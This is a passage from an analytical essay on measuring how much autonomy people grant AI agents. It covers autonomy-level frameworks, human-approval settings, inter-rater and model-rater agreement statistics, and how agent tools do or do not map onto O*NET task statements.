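Each added dimension needs its own validation. The three-axis scheme contains 71,550 ratings, and it is not obvious what outside record could confirm that a task requires "judgement in context". Rating the dimensions separately is an improvement because a single score hides these judgements, but it also multiplies the validation work, which critics say was never done for the original index.

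A bigger problem for measuring autonomy is that the rebuilt measures describe technical potential and don't track deployment or job loss. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes the same limit in two leading exposure measures. Mouchel and colleagues ask whether AI could halve the time a task takes, as do Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. Putka and colleagues come closer to measuring autonomy because they define automation by the absence of human approval, but their indices would show whether AI can work without approval, not whether anyone lets it.

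If the company with the 40 invoices dropped its approval step, its agent would gain autonomy but none of these scores would change. By the rebuilders' own reasoning, a score that stays the same when autonomy changes does not measure autonomy. Most of them would probably agree, since they set out to measure exposure, which Mouchel and colleagues explicitly distinguish from adoption.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tested a rating of the consequences of failure, which bears on delegation, but set it aside for later work. Such a rating could show which tasks are risky to hand over. Learning whether people take that risk into account would still require records of what they hand over.

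## The case for measuring delegation directly

Removing an approval step makes an agent more autonomous without changing its task. Researchers who want to measure delegation directly therefore treat autonomy as a property of a deployment, meaning a particular agent with a particular setup, working for particular people. If they are right, a better task list or a more accurate classifier won't make it possible to measure autonomy from tasks, because the task alone doesn't determine how autonomous the agent is.

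### Why a task has no autonomy level

Suppose three companies give the same agent the same invoices. At the first, a clerk approves every posting. At the second, the agent posts the invoices that match and a clerk reviews the exceptions on Friday. At the third, the agent runs overnight and nobody checks its work. A classifier could correctly label all three logs "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information", but the labels would not show how the companies differ in their oversight of the agent.

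Anthropic's study of agent use attributes the difference to the model's behaviour, the user's way of supervising it and the design of the product. Claude Code, for instance, asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, so a newcomer who approves each step may just be accepting the default. In a separate piece on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes four layers that affect what an agent does: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model), the tools and the environment. An O*NET statement describes a piece of human work and does not cover how those layers are set up.

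Stein's *How are AI agents used?* draws a related distinction between an agent's action space and its autonomy. The action space is the set of actions an agent's tools let it take. ChatGPT, for example, can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a Drive tool, or supplies a browser or code tool along with the right credentials. Autonomy depends on how the agent is configured. Alexa and Siri come configured to check with the user at most steps, while a programmer can set Claude Code to carry out many steps from one prompt, or even to skip permission checks altogether. Stein's collection of tools is therefore evidence about action space only. The growing share of action tools means that agents can change more things, but it isn't evidence that people supervise them less.

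An agent can have a small action space and a lot of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent that has only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background, doing large volumes of sums. They compare it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, even though it can do much less.

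Task maps can indicate autonomy only if the task predicts it, and in the best test so far it predicted little. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, who rated how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 software activities on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1 percent. About 53 percent of developers gave high autonomy for testing and 34 percent for planning, but the ratings for both activities covered the whole scale.

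This is good evidence that people matter more than activities within programming, though it relies on developers' own reports, and the two factors together leave 70 percent of the variance unexplained. It is weaker evidence about the economy as a whole, because testing and planning have more in common than testing and paying suppliers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 US adults considered 45 scenarios from nine areas of life, and their willingness to automate varied substantially between areas. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) found that even among developers, most of the 448 people surveyed would accept more autonomy in development and infrastructure work than in design and work with people. Both surveys asked what people would accept, and people don't always set up their agents accordingly. The three surveys suggest that a task label can help predict how much autonomy an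 agent has, and that how much it helps depends on how varied the tasks are, but the label can't establish how autonomous any one deployment is.

### Instruments that score the arrangement

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they run the same request at all five levels while keeping the model, tools and environment fixed. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

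| Level | User's role | How the work goes | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Runs everything |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | Can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user which literature to pursue | Can pause the agent and request changes |
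| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone, returning for login details or to confirm the report's format | Approves or refuses |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report | Can read the logs and switch the agent off |

On this scale, the invoice company where a clerk approves every posting is near the bottom, and the one where nobody checks the postings is at or near the top. Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent's level. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher, and would have to renew the certificate after a change such as adding a tool that can edit a database.

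However, their proposed test fits poorly with their definition. An evaluator first runs the agent on a benchmark with no help and rates it L5 if it reaches a set pass mark. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until it passes. But an agent that can finish every task alone would score L5 even if its developer had built it to stop for approval. The test is closer to a measure of capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. The levels also describe what a product allows, so an agent whose user approves everything unread is rated L4 but operates at something like L5. Feng and colleagues call this danger rubber stamping.

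Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that autonomy alone is not enough to describe an agent, so they rate each agent on four properties. Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy depends on how much the agent can change its surroundings and on whether those surroundings are simulated, reached through people, or physical. Goal complexity is the agent's ability to break an aim into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

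The profiles separate systems that a single scale would group together. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both rate A.3, meaning that they do most of their tasks independently but depend on people for critical decisions. AlphaGo can affect only a game board, so it gets E.1 for efficacy and G.1 for generality, while Claude gets E.3 and G.3. A Waymo car rates higher than Claude on autonomy (A.4) and lower on generality (G.2). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile changes when someone adds tools or memory, or deploys the system differently, and they recommend reassessing agents for each deployment. However, their four examples each rate a product in its typical use. Several of the autonomy levels also describe what a system "can" do, which makes it easy to confuse the autonomy people have granted a system with its capability.

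Neither of these frameworks came with a method for rating thousands of agents. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to supply one by reading code. Stein, who later wrote the study of MCP tools, was one of the two lead researchers. They looked at orchestration code, the software that passes messages between a language model, its tools and its users, in applications built with an open-source framework called AutoGen. Raters scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

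- **Actions:** whether the agent can only converse, use set tools, or run any code it writes.
- **Environment:** whether limits or a sealed container keep it away from the computer it runs on.
- **Orchestration:** whether the exchanges between agents follow a fixed path, stop after a set number of rounds, or can go on indefinitely.
- **Human in the loop:** whether the agent consults a person at every step, only about when to finish, or never.
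- **Observability:** whether users get dashboards, logs or nothing.

The first two attributes measure impact and the other three measure oversight. Raters do much of the scoring by finding particular settings. AutoGen, for example, has a human-input setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", so a rater can often score that attribute from a single line of code.

Cihon and colleagues had three raters score ten applications, with an overall kappa of 0.64, which is respectable for a first attempt. Agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers can add tools that the framework's own code doesn't show. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human involvement. Most developers kept the framework's default settings, which suggests that whoever writes the defaults strongly influences how much supervision agents get.

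Code inspection costs little and doesn't require running a possibly dangerous agent. If a company's approval step were in the code, inspection would detect its removal, because the setting would change from "always" to "never". But it would not detect that a clerk had stopped reading the postings before clicking "approve". Cihon and colleagues raise a harder case, in which one agent needs approval after trying several search tools and another needs it after each mouse click. The setting alone doesn't show which has more autonomy, because that depends on what each agent does between approvals. Ten applications are also too few to show that the method would work on thousands.

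### Human involvement on O*NET's own tasks

None of these instruments uses O\*NET. The main attempt to measure human involvement in O\*NET tasks is the Human Agency Scale. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) used the scale to build a database called WORKBank. It covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations, drawn from 2,131 O\*NET tasks that people do on computers at least once a month. The ratings come from 1,500 workers in those occupations and 52 AI experts.

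The scale runs opposite to Feng's. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to do its best. H3 is an equal partnership that does better than either side alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues don't treat a higher level as better, since some tasks suit automation and others suit working together.

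Workers and experts gave the same level for only 26.9 percent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level for 47.5 percent, meaning that they saw a larger role for people than the experts thought necessary, and a lower level for the remaining quarter. H3 was the most common worker rating in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts rated 16 occupations mostly H1, including computer programmers, but rated information technology project managers mostly H4, a difference that a label such as "computing occupations" would hide.

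The experts didn't agree closely with one another either. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.511 (a statistic similar to kappa), even though Shao and colleagues had brought in extra reviewers when the ratings for a task were too far apart. How much workers wanted AI to take over a task also depended only slightly on the task. In a separate analysis, differences between tasks accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in these views that remained after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. The figure rose to about 40 percent for 238 tasks on which workers had relatively similar and distinctive views, but choosing tasks that way almost guarantees a higher figure.

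The database also contains no data on delegation. Workers answered a question about how much collaboration "would be needed" if an AI system were to assist, and Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the level workers want. The experts rated what agents could do in early 2025, so their ratings probably became outdated quickly. A bookkeeper might rate invoice matching H3, and that rating would stay the same if the employer later dropped the approval step, which the bookkeeper may have had no say in. Workers' desire for automation is also a poor predictor of how much they use it. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26 percent of the Claude conversations that Handa and colleagues had mapped. In a later survey, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), 202 workers rated 171 O*NET tasks, again by how much human agency they thought each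 task required.

### Objections and replies

Measuring delegation alone loses the link to jobs and wages. An economist who knows that an agent runs at L4 still doesn't know whose work it is doing, how many people do that work or what they earn. The natural solution is to record both, labelling each action with a task and separately noting how much supervision it had. Anthropic's study partly does this by rating the autonomy of individual tool calls and sorting them by field of work.

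Ready-made delegation scores for occupations may be useful, but if they aren't based on the records, they still measure judged capability. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), language models judged how much of each occupational task an agent could take on. The resulting index was 81.8 percent for managers and 12.3 percent for elementary occupations, and it ranked the occupational groups in the same order as exposure indices do.

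Access to data is a more serious difficulty, because companies hold most of the records of how people supervise agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. For platforms where customers can build their own agents, the index describes the most capable version customers could readily set up, which may be far from what most of them run. The companies' own records are also incomplete. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably link separate API requests into one session or see whether a customer's staff check the results afterwards.

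Outsiders can still get some evidence by reading open-source code, as Cihon and colleagues did, or by surveying users, as Wu and colleagues did. Certificates like those Feng and colleagues propose would require developers to hand over an agent for testing. None of these methods shows how a particular firm supervises its agents day to day. But usage maps depend on the same private logs, so the objection favours task labels less than it first appears to.

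The remaining objection is that researchers disagree on a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role, while *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the complexity of the tasks an agent can reliably handle without help. As a result, "level 3" can mean an agent that leads and consults its user (Feng and colleagues), an equal partnership (Shao and colleagues), or an AI collaborator working under the user's approval (*You Shall Not Pass!*). Staufer and colleagues had to match two of the scales to choose their agents, pairing Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's third level above zero with Feng's L2. Wu and colleagues tried Feng's levels in a pilot and dropped them because participants found them hard to interpret.

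There are some signs of agreement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts Feng's five levels unchanged. Others doubt that one scale is worth having. A single number would merge four things that the adults surveyed in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* distinguished: how much of a task the AI carries out, how closely it works with them, how much it leads and who has the final say.

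*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that research on delegation does not need a single autonomy score. Researchers would instead look for evidence that a system stays within its authorisation, exposes the results and side effects of its actions, and returns to a safe state when something goes wrong. For the invoices, that could mean recording whether a person must approve a payment before the money leaves, whether anyone can reverse it, and who is notified when a match fails. An auditor could check all three without deciding whether the agent is at level 3 or level 4.

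## Do raters agree on which task an agent is doing?

A record of how closely people supervise an agent is more useful if it also names the agent's task, because the task can be linked to an occupation and its wages. The task label has to be correct, but there is no definitive set of labels to check it against. O*NET describes what people do at work, but it doesn't specify which tool calls count as which task. Researchers therefore test a classifier by comparing its labels with those of human raters, and the raters' labels with one another.

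### Why 78 percent can be weak agreement

Suppose two raters sort 100 agent tools into "software" and "other", and each puts 80 of them in software. If they ignored the descriptions and labelled at random in those proportions, both would choose software 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would choose other 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters cover:

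kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree on 78 tools, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.31. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each rater had put only half of the tools in software, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 78 matches would give a kappa of 0.56.

The low figure points to a real weakness, though it may seem harsh on raters who weren't guessing. In the example, both raters choose software for 69 tools and other for 9, and they disagree on the remaining 22. Of the 20 tools that one rater places outside software, the other agrees on only 9. Any study of where agents work outside software depends on those 20 tools.

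Real labels can also show similar percent agreement but very different agreement beyond chance. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) compared people's ratings of tasks' exposure to AI with GPT-4's. When only tasks that a language model alone could speed up enough counted as exposed, people and GPT-4 agreed 80.8 percent of the time. When tasks that would also need extra software were included, they agreed 82.1 percent of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.22 for the narrow group and 0.65 for the broad one. Both sides put only about 15 percent of tasks in the narrow group, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.23. The broad group held about half of all tasks, so chance agreement was about 50 percent and kappa is roughly 0.64.

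Eloundou and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its labels closer to a set of human labels, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. On the broad count, GPT-4's labels under two versions of the instructions matched each other 82.4 percent of the time, hardly more often than GPT-4's labels matched people's.

### Blind labels for agents' tools

Merlin Stein's *How are AI agents used?* compares human labels with a classifier's on a task map for agents. Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning, who chose among the map's 12 top-level headings without seeing the classifier's choice. Six labelled 100 MCP servers and eight labelled 100 tools. They matched the classifier on 78 percent of servers (kappa 0.32) and 74 percent of tools (kappa 0.57).

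Stein describes the 0.32 as agreement among the human raters in the main text, but as their agreement with the classifier in the appendix. The arithmetic slightly favours the main text. If 78 percent and 0.32 describe the same comparison, chance agreement must have been about 68 percent, as in the example where both raters put 80 percent of tools in software. But the classifier put only 68 percent of all servers in software, and labels spread that way would match by chance about 49 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence, because the 100 sampled servers may have included more software than the full collection.

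If the 0.32 measures agreement among the people, they probably agreed on only about 65 percent of servers, and there is no firm standard for judging the classifier. If it measures the classifier's agreement with them, people may agree well among themselves, and a better model might fix the problem.

Stein checked other labels in the same way:

| What the raters labelled | Match with classifier (%) | Kappa |
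|---|---|---|
| Task heading of a server | 78 | 0.32 |
| Task heading of a tool | 74 | 0.57 |
| Whether a tool gathers information, analyses it or acts | 81 | 0.7 |
| Whether a server opens up unrestricted environments, such as the web | 72 | 0.3 |
| How far a server can carry out payments | 83 | 0.42 |

The labels that sort tools into gathering, analysing and acting are the most reliable, which supports Stein's finding that action tools' share of downloads more than doubled. The rise in general-purpose tools is smaller and is based on a much less reliable label.

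The evidence is thinner below the 12 headings. Stein reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on fewer than 70 percent of labels at the finer levels, and therefore focuses on totals for the 12 headings and for occupations. If every tool has one right label, two models that disagree can't both be right. Two models that agree on 70 percent of labels can therefore have an average accuracy of at most 85 percent. They would reach 85 percent only if they were right whenever they agreed and one of them was right whenever they differed. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since both models could give the same wrong label.

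The raters' background is another limitation. People trained in machine learning can tell what a tool does, but they may see a database query as IT work where a bookkeeper would see a step in reconciling accounts. The classifier may well make the same mistake, which would raise its agreement with the raters.

### Grading a label is easier than choosing one

Handa and colleagues got much better figures for Claude conversations with a different kind of test. They judged whether each choice the classifier made going down their tree of tasks was acceptable. They accepted 95.3 percent of choices at the top level, 91.3 percent at the middle level and 86 percent for single tasks. If a wrong choice at one level makes every choice below it wrong, then at each level the classifier makes a mistake on about one in twenty of the conversations it had classified acceptably up to that point.

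The gap between the two tests' results arises largely because one measures whether raters choose the same label, while the other measures whether a judge accepts a label already chosen. An invoice log could reasonably go under the bookkeepers' statement about matching order forms with invoices or the one about reconciling records and reporting discrepancies. Two blind raters who find both equally suitable and pick one at random will agree 50 percent of the time, but a judge who sees either label will accept it every time. A judge who sees the model's answer first may also be inclined to accept it, and Stein chose a blind design partly in response to the earlier method.

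Asking whether a label is acceptable is a reasonable way to check whether the classifier makes silly mistakes. But a map also counts labels, and the counts depend on which of two acceptable labels the classifier chooses. If it always chooses the statement about matching, the one about reconciling will look like a task nobody uses AI for. Handa and colleagues let Claude assign up to three tasks to each conversation and found similar overall results, which is some reassurance about the broad pattern.

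The mapping of agent benchmarks in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* has the same weakness. GPT-5 read each test problem and chose every matching path through two sets of categories, one for fields of work and one for skills. The main text reports a check of 90 examples by two annotators, with agreement of 90.9 percent for fields and 89.3 percent for skills. The appendix describes a check of 20 examples from each benchmark by three graduate students, with agreement of 92 and 93 percent. These may be two separate checks or two accounts of one. The students graded the model's answers as fully correct, fully wrong, incomplete or containing extras, so they weren't labelling blind.

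Those figures also exclude the problems GPT-5 couldn't place. It returned no field of work for 8.0 percent of examples and an invalid one for 0.8 percent. Many of the remaining disagreements came from vague problems. For example, "build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because someone has to program it. Agents' tools are hard to classify for the same reason whenever software does the work of another profession.

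### Agreement on chatbot conversations

Tomlinson and colleagues let raters give each conversation more than one label, but the raters still agreed only moderately. Three of the researchers independently labelled 195 Bing Copilot conversations, doing the work themselves because the text was too sensitive to show outsiders. For each conversation, they chose from 20 candidate work activities for what the user wanted and 20 for what the AI did. They used 95 conversations to adjust the prompts and the other 100 for the test.

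On the test conversations, kappas between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 and averaged about 0.51. The classifier's kappas with the three researchers ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 and averaged about 0.40. Raw agreement was well over 90 percent, but that means little because most activities don't fit most conversations. Two raters who each marked 5 of 100 activities at random would agree on more than 90 percent of them.

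Tomlinson and colleagues found even moderate agreement encouraging, because people can often make a good case both for and against a label. They point out that the two human annotators in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations agreed with each other on a similar task with a kappa of only 0.27. When people agree so little, a classifier's low score against any one of them could reflect that person's labels as much as the classifier's.

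The classifier judges all 332 of O*NET's intermediate activities, but the check drew its candidates only from the 100 closest to GPT-4o's own summary of the conversation, so the check would also have missed any wrong label among the other 232.

Tomlinson and colleagues' occupation scores also use two ratings that are less reliable than the activity labels. The first is whether the AI completed the user's task. In a later test on public ChatGPT conversations, the model's kappas with two people were 0.29 and 0.12, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.25. The second is how much of an activity the AI could handle, on a six-point scale. Pairs of researchers differed by about one point on average, and the model differed from them by slightly more, compared with 1.94 points for random ratings. The effect on the scores is probably limited, because they depend mostly on which activities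 appear in the data at all.

A classifier validated on one set of records may not work as well on another. Counts and colleagues used the same classifier on workplace conversations with M365 Copilot and referred readers to the earlier paper for its validation. They found an average of 1.68 activities in what users wanted and 3.26 in what Copilot did, about half of the Bing figures. Office conversations may cover fewer activities, or the classifier may behave differently on them, and a test on a consumer chatbot can't show which explanation is right.

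Low agreement also doesn't show who is wrong. In *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025), GPT-4o and 24 human annotators agreed on whether the work was predictable for 66 percent of tasks, whether it was mental or physical for 73 percent, and whether people did it alone or together for 79 percent. Three of the researchers then settled the disputes, siding with GPT-4o in more than 80 percent of those about predictability and collaboration but only 52 percent of those about mental and physical work. They concluded that GPT-4o's labels were accurate. The hired annotators may have been careless, but the researchers were running the study, so their judgments don't independently confirm that the model was right.

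### How disagreement between models reaches the results

Most researchers who use a language model as a rater choose one model and treat its labels as data. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, tested how much that choice matters. They gave nine models from three companies the same instructions for rating how far AI could help with 1,100 combinations of a work task and an occupational group. They then weighted the ratings by how important British workers had said each task was to their jobs.

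The models ranked jobs by exposure in largely the same order, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs they rated as highly exposed, with scores above 0.5, ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending only on the model.

Henseke and colleagues also measured how well one rating reproduces another's ranking when a single feature of the process changes, with 1 as perfect consistency:

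| What changed | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

A team that reruns one model on one prompt sees only the variation in the top two rows, so it will overestimate how reliable its labels are. Upgrading to a newer model from the same company can change the ranking as much as switching to another company's model.

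Henseke and colleagues ran every later analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings. They reported the range of results and a pooled estimate whose margin of error includes the spread between models. In an analysis of pay, the gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed after 2022 under all nine models, and disagreement between the models accounted for about 5 percent of the uncertainty. In an analysis of job adverts that allowed for remote work, disagreement accounted for 98 percent. Seven models gave a significant positive association with exposure and two gave a small negative one, so a study that used only one model could have reported a clear result that another model would not reproduce.

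A large dataset leaves little sampling error, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of rater. In a usage map built from a million conversations, the sampling error on a share of about 37 percent is roughly a twentieth of a percentage point, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labels. For agents' tools, this uncertainty could be measured by classifying all 177,436 tools with several models and publishing the software share that each one produces.

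Averaging the models' ratings reduces only some kinds of error. For n raters, each with reliability r, the reliability of the average is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Nine raters at 0.75 therefore reach 0.96, the figure Henseke and colleagues report. They split each rating into the true exposure, an error that all the models share, an error particular to one model or family, and random noise. Averaging shrinks the last two. The shared error remains in full because it is the same in every rating, and comparing the models' ratings can't separate it from the true exposure.

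Models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text, including what people have written about which jobs AI will change. Tomlinson and colleagues think GPT-4o's training data very likely included O*NET. If nine models learned to treat anything involving a database as IT work, they would agree on the wrong task for the invoice tool.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) compared ratings from four open-weight models with those of 31 experts on 100 O*NET work activities. The rank correlation between the models and the experts was 0.876 for how well AI could perform an activity. For how much harm a failure would do, it was only 0.57 with technology experts and 0.53 with experts in law, ethics and management.

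For the 49 activities where all four models gave the same risk rating, the experts' averages were within 0.2 points of the models' on a five-point scale. For the 34 where the models differed most, the law and management group rated the risk 0.35 points higher than the models did on average. The models' ratings were therefore closer to the experts' when the models agreed with each other. Where they disagreed, adding more models of the same kind might not have closed the gap.

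### Do the errors cancel?

A task map's totals may be about right even when some labels are wrong, because a classifier that labels some finance tools as software may also label some software tools as finance. This argument works well for random errors in a numerical score, such as Stein's stakes score.

For category labels, errors cancel only if equal numbers of tools move in each direction, which is unlikely when one category is much larger than the rest. If 800 of 1,000 tools are actually software, and the classifier mislabels 10 percent of the software tools and 10 percent of the others, it moves 80 tools out of software and only 20 in. The map then shows 74 percent software instead of 80. A million tools with the same mix and error rates would still give 74 percent.

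Classification errors can distort small categories more than large ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tools make payments. The classifier finds 45 of them but also wrongly labels 2 percent of the other 950, or 19 tools, as payment tools. The map then shows 64 payment tools, 28 percent too many, and about three in ten of them are mislabeled. A regulator looking for risky agents would probably care more about this category than about software.

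Systematic errors distort trends less. With the 10 percent error rates in the first example, any change in the true software share appears on the map at 80 percent of its size, but in the right direction. That supports using maps to follow change over time, provided the error rates stay the same. The rates may change if researchers switch to a newer classifier, or if the tool descriptions change as AI agents write more of them.

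Researchers can also correct the totals if they know the error rates. In the software example, they would subtract the share of other tools wrongly labelled as software (0.10) from the measured share (0.74), then divide by the difference between the share of software tools correctly labelled (0.90) and that same 0.10. This gives 0.64 / 0.80, or the true 80 percent. Kappa isn't enough for this calculation because it doesn't show which way the errors go. The error rates have to come from labels more trustworthy than the classifier's.

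### Blind labels from people who do the job

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that good labels need people who do the work or know it in depth. Their own raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and most didn't know which jobs an activity belonged to when they rated it. Stein likewise calls for O*NET experts to validate the mapping of agents' tools.

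A decisive test would have at least two bookkeepers review each agent log or tool description without seeing the classifier's label. Each would independently mark every O*NET statement that describes the work, or none if none fits, so that the classifier isn't penalised for choosing one of two equally good answers. The sample would also have to include records that the classifier had assigned to other occupations, to detect bookkeeping it had missed as well as work it had wrongly labelled as bookkeeping.

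If the bookkeepers agreed with one another but not with the classifier, the classifier would be wrong, and their labels would provide the error rates needed to correct the map. If they disagreed among themselves, the task statements would be too vague for classifying this work, and a better model wouldn't help.

Privacy is the main obstacle, since companies can't show customers' logs to a panel of outside bookkeepers. Stein's collection is the easiest place to start, because its tool descriptions are public and bookkeepers could read them without seeing anyone's accounts.

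## Does the task list contain the work agents do?

The bookkeepers in that test could decide that no statement describes a given tool. If they often did, a better classifier would not help, because it can only choose statements from the list. O*NET's analysts wrote the statements to describe what people do for a living. Agents' tools often do much smaller pieces of work, and some do things that have never been anybody's job, such as helping one agent find another.

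### One tool in forty

The largest test so far comes from *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a paper by the research lab of the AI company Cohere. The lab collected the names and descriptions of 696,291 tools from 123,069 MCP servers that seven public directories listed in May 2026, counting each server once even if it appeared in several directories. It then paired each tool with the nearest O*NET task statement, and a language model judged whether the tool carries out that task. A tool does not count as carrying out the task if it only informs someone who is doing it, or if it handles one step of a process that a person still coordinates.

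Only about 18,000 of the tools, or 2.6 percent, passed. They match 1,380 task statements, which Cohere estimates cover about 15 percent of the O*NET work that software could perform. Graphic designers are among the best covered, with tools for 11 of the 15 tasks software could do in their occupation's list. More than a thousand of the designers' tools match the same statement, "Use computer software to generate new images."

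That statement is broad enough that one tool could carry out the task alone. The bookkeepers' statement about matching order forms with invoices also requires recording the necessary information, so a tool that only did the matching would probably fail. The pass rate therefore depends partly on how analysts phrased each task, and they weren't thinking about software tools when they wrote the statements.

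At the other extreme, 419 of the 923 occupations have no tools, and Cohere describes them as showing no agentic tool activity "of any kind". That seems too strong. If the figure comes from the same strict matching, as it appears to, an occupation could have fifty tools that each do one step of its work and still be among the 419. Each statement also belongs to only one occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, so a tool matched to a billing clerks' statement adds nothing to the bookkeepers' count, however similar the work. Many of the 419 probably do consist of physical work that no MCP tool could perform, but the count doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

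### What the other tools do

Cohere grouped the unmatched tools by similarity and got 1,136 categories that describe some kind of work. Most contain familiar work divided up differently from O*NET's tasks:

- **Finer than any statement (693 categories).** O*NET has a task that includes the words "maintain configuration control", which means keeping track of the approved versions of a system. The collection has dozens of tools that each do one part of it.
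- **Spanning several statements (411 categories).** Tools for managing meeting transcripts collect, organise and analyse them, which O*NET records as separate tasks.
- **No plausible counterpart (35 categories).** These include choosing synthetic voices, developing and switching AI personas, and assessing whether an agent can be trusted.

Another large group of tools supports agents by registering them, helping them discover one another, and managing their sessions and identities. Cohere calls this work unprecedented but treats it as overhead of automation rather than a new kind of output.

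The three groups sum to 1,139 categories, three more than the stated total of 1,136, even before adding any categories for running agents, which Cohere does not count. Some categories may have two labels, the categories for running agents may fall outside the 1,136, or one of the figures may be wrong. The difference of three hardly matters. The missing count matters more, because there is a strong case that tools for running agents are work that O*NET lacks, and Cohere's figure of about 3 percent for new work excludes them.

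The counts are also of categories, and one category may hold a dozen tools or several thousand. We therefore know that 61 percent of unmatched categories are finer than a task statement, but not what share of unmatched tools are. Some tools may belong to no category. When Stein clustered MCP servers by their descriptions for *How are AI agents used?*, about a quarter fitted no cluster.

To check the sorting, Cohere's researchers labelled a sample of 120 categories without seeing the model's answers. Their results were similar, with slightly fewer categories of new work. This reasonably supports the view that most unmatched tools do familiar work that is divided up in unfamiliar ways. It is much weaker evidence about the new work, because a random sample of 120 would contain only about four of the 35 new-work categories, and "slightly fewer" could mean a difference of one or two. Cohere reports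 no agreement rate for the sample.

The sample also tested only the sorting of unmatched categories, not the earlier step in which the model rejected 97.4 percent of the tools. If the model wrongly accepted 1 percent of the tools it should have rejected, nearly 7,000 of the 18,000 matches would be false. If it missed half of the tools that execute a task, the true share of such tools would be about 5 percent. So the share is probably small, but the list of occupations that have tools is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

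### How the question changes the result

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein also used a language model to match MCP tools to O*NET, but the prompt told the model to pick the single best option at each level of the task tree and did not let it answer that nothing fitted. Stein did allow the answer "None" in a separate prompt that classified tools as gathering, analysing or acting.

| | Stein | Cohere |
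|---|---|---|
| When the researchers collected the tools | October 2025 and February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Tools | 177,436 | 696,291 |
| Question for the model | Which task fits this tool best? | Does this tool carry out the closest task? |
| Can the model reject every task? | No | Yes |
| Tools matched to a task | All | 2.6% |
| Task statements with at least one tool | 2,060 | 1,380 |

Stein's collection is a quarter of the size of Cohere's but covers about 50% more task statements. The collections come from different months and directories, but the difference in the question is almost certainly the main reason that one study matches every tool to a task and the other matches almost none.

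The invoice agent shows the limits of each question. Suppose it has four tools, which open an invoice, look up a purchase order, post a payment and flag a mismatch. Under Stein's question, all four match a task in bookkeeping or IT. Under Cohere's, all four probably fail because each does only one step. If the developer packaged the same steps as a single tool called "reconcile invoices", that tool might well pass, although the company would get the same work done either way.

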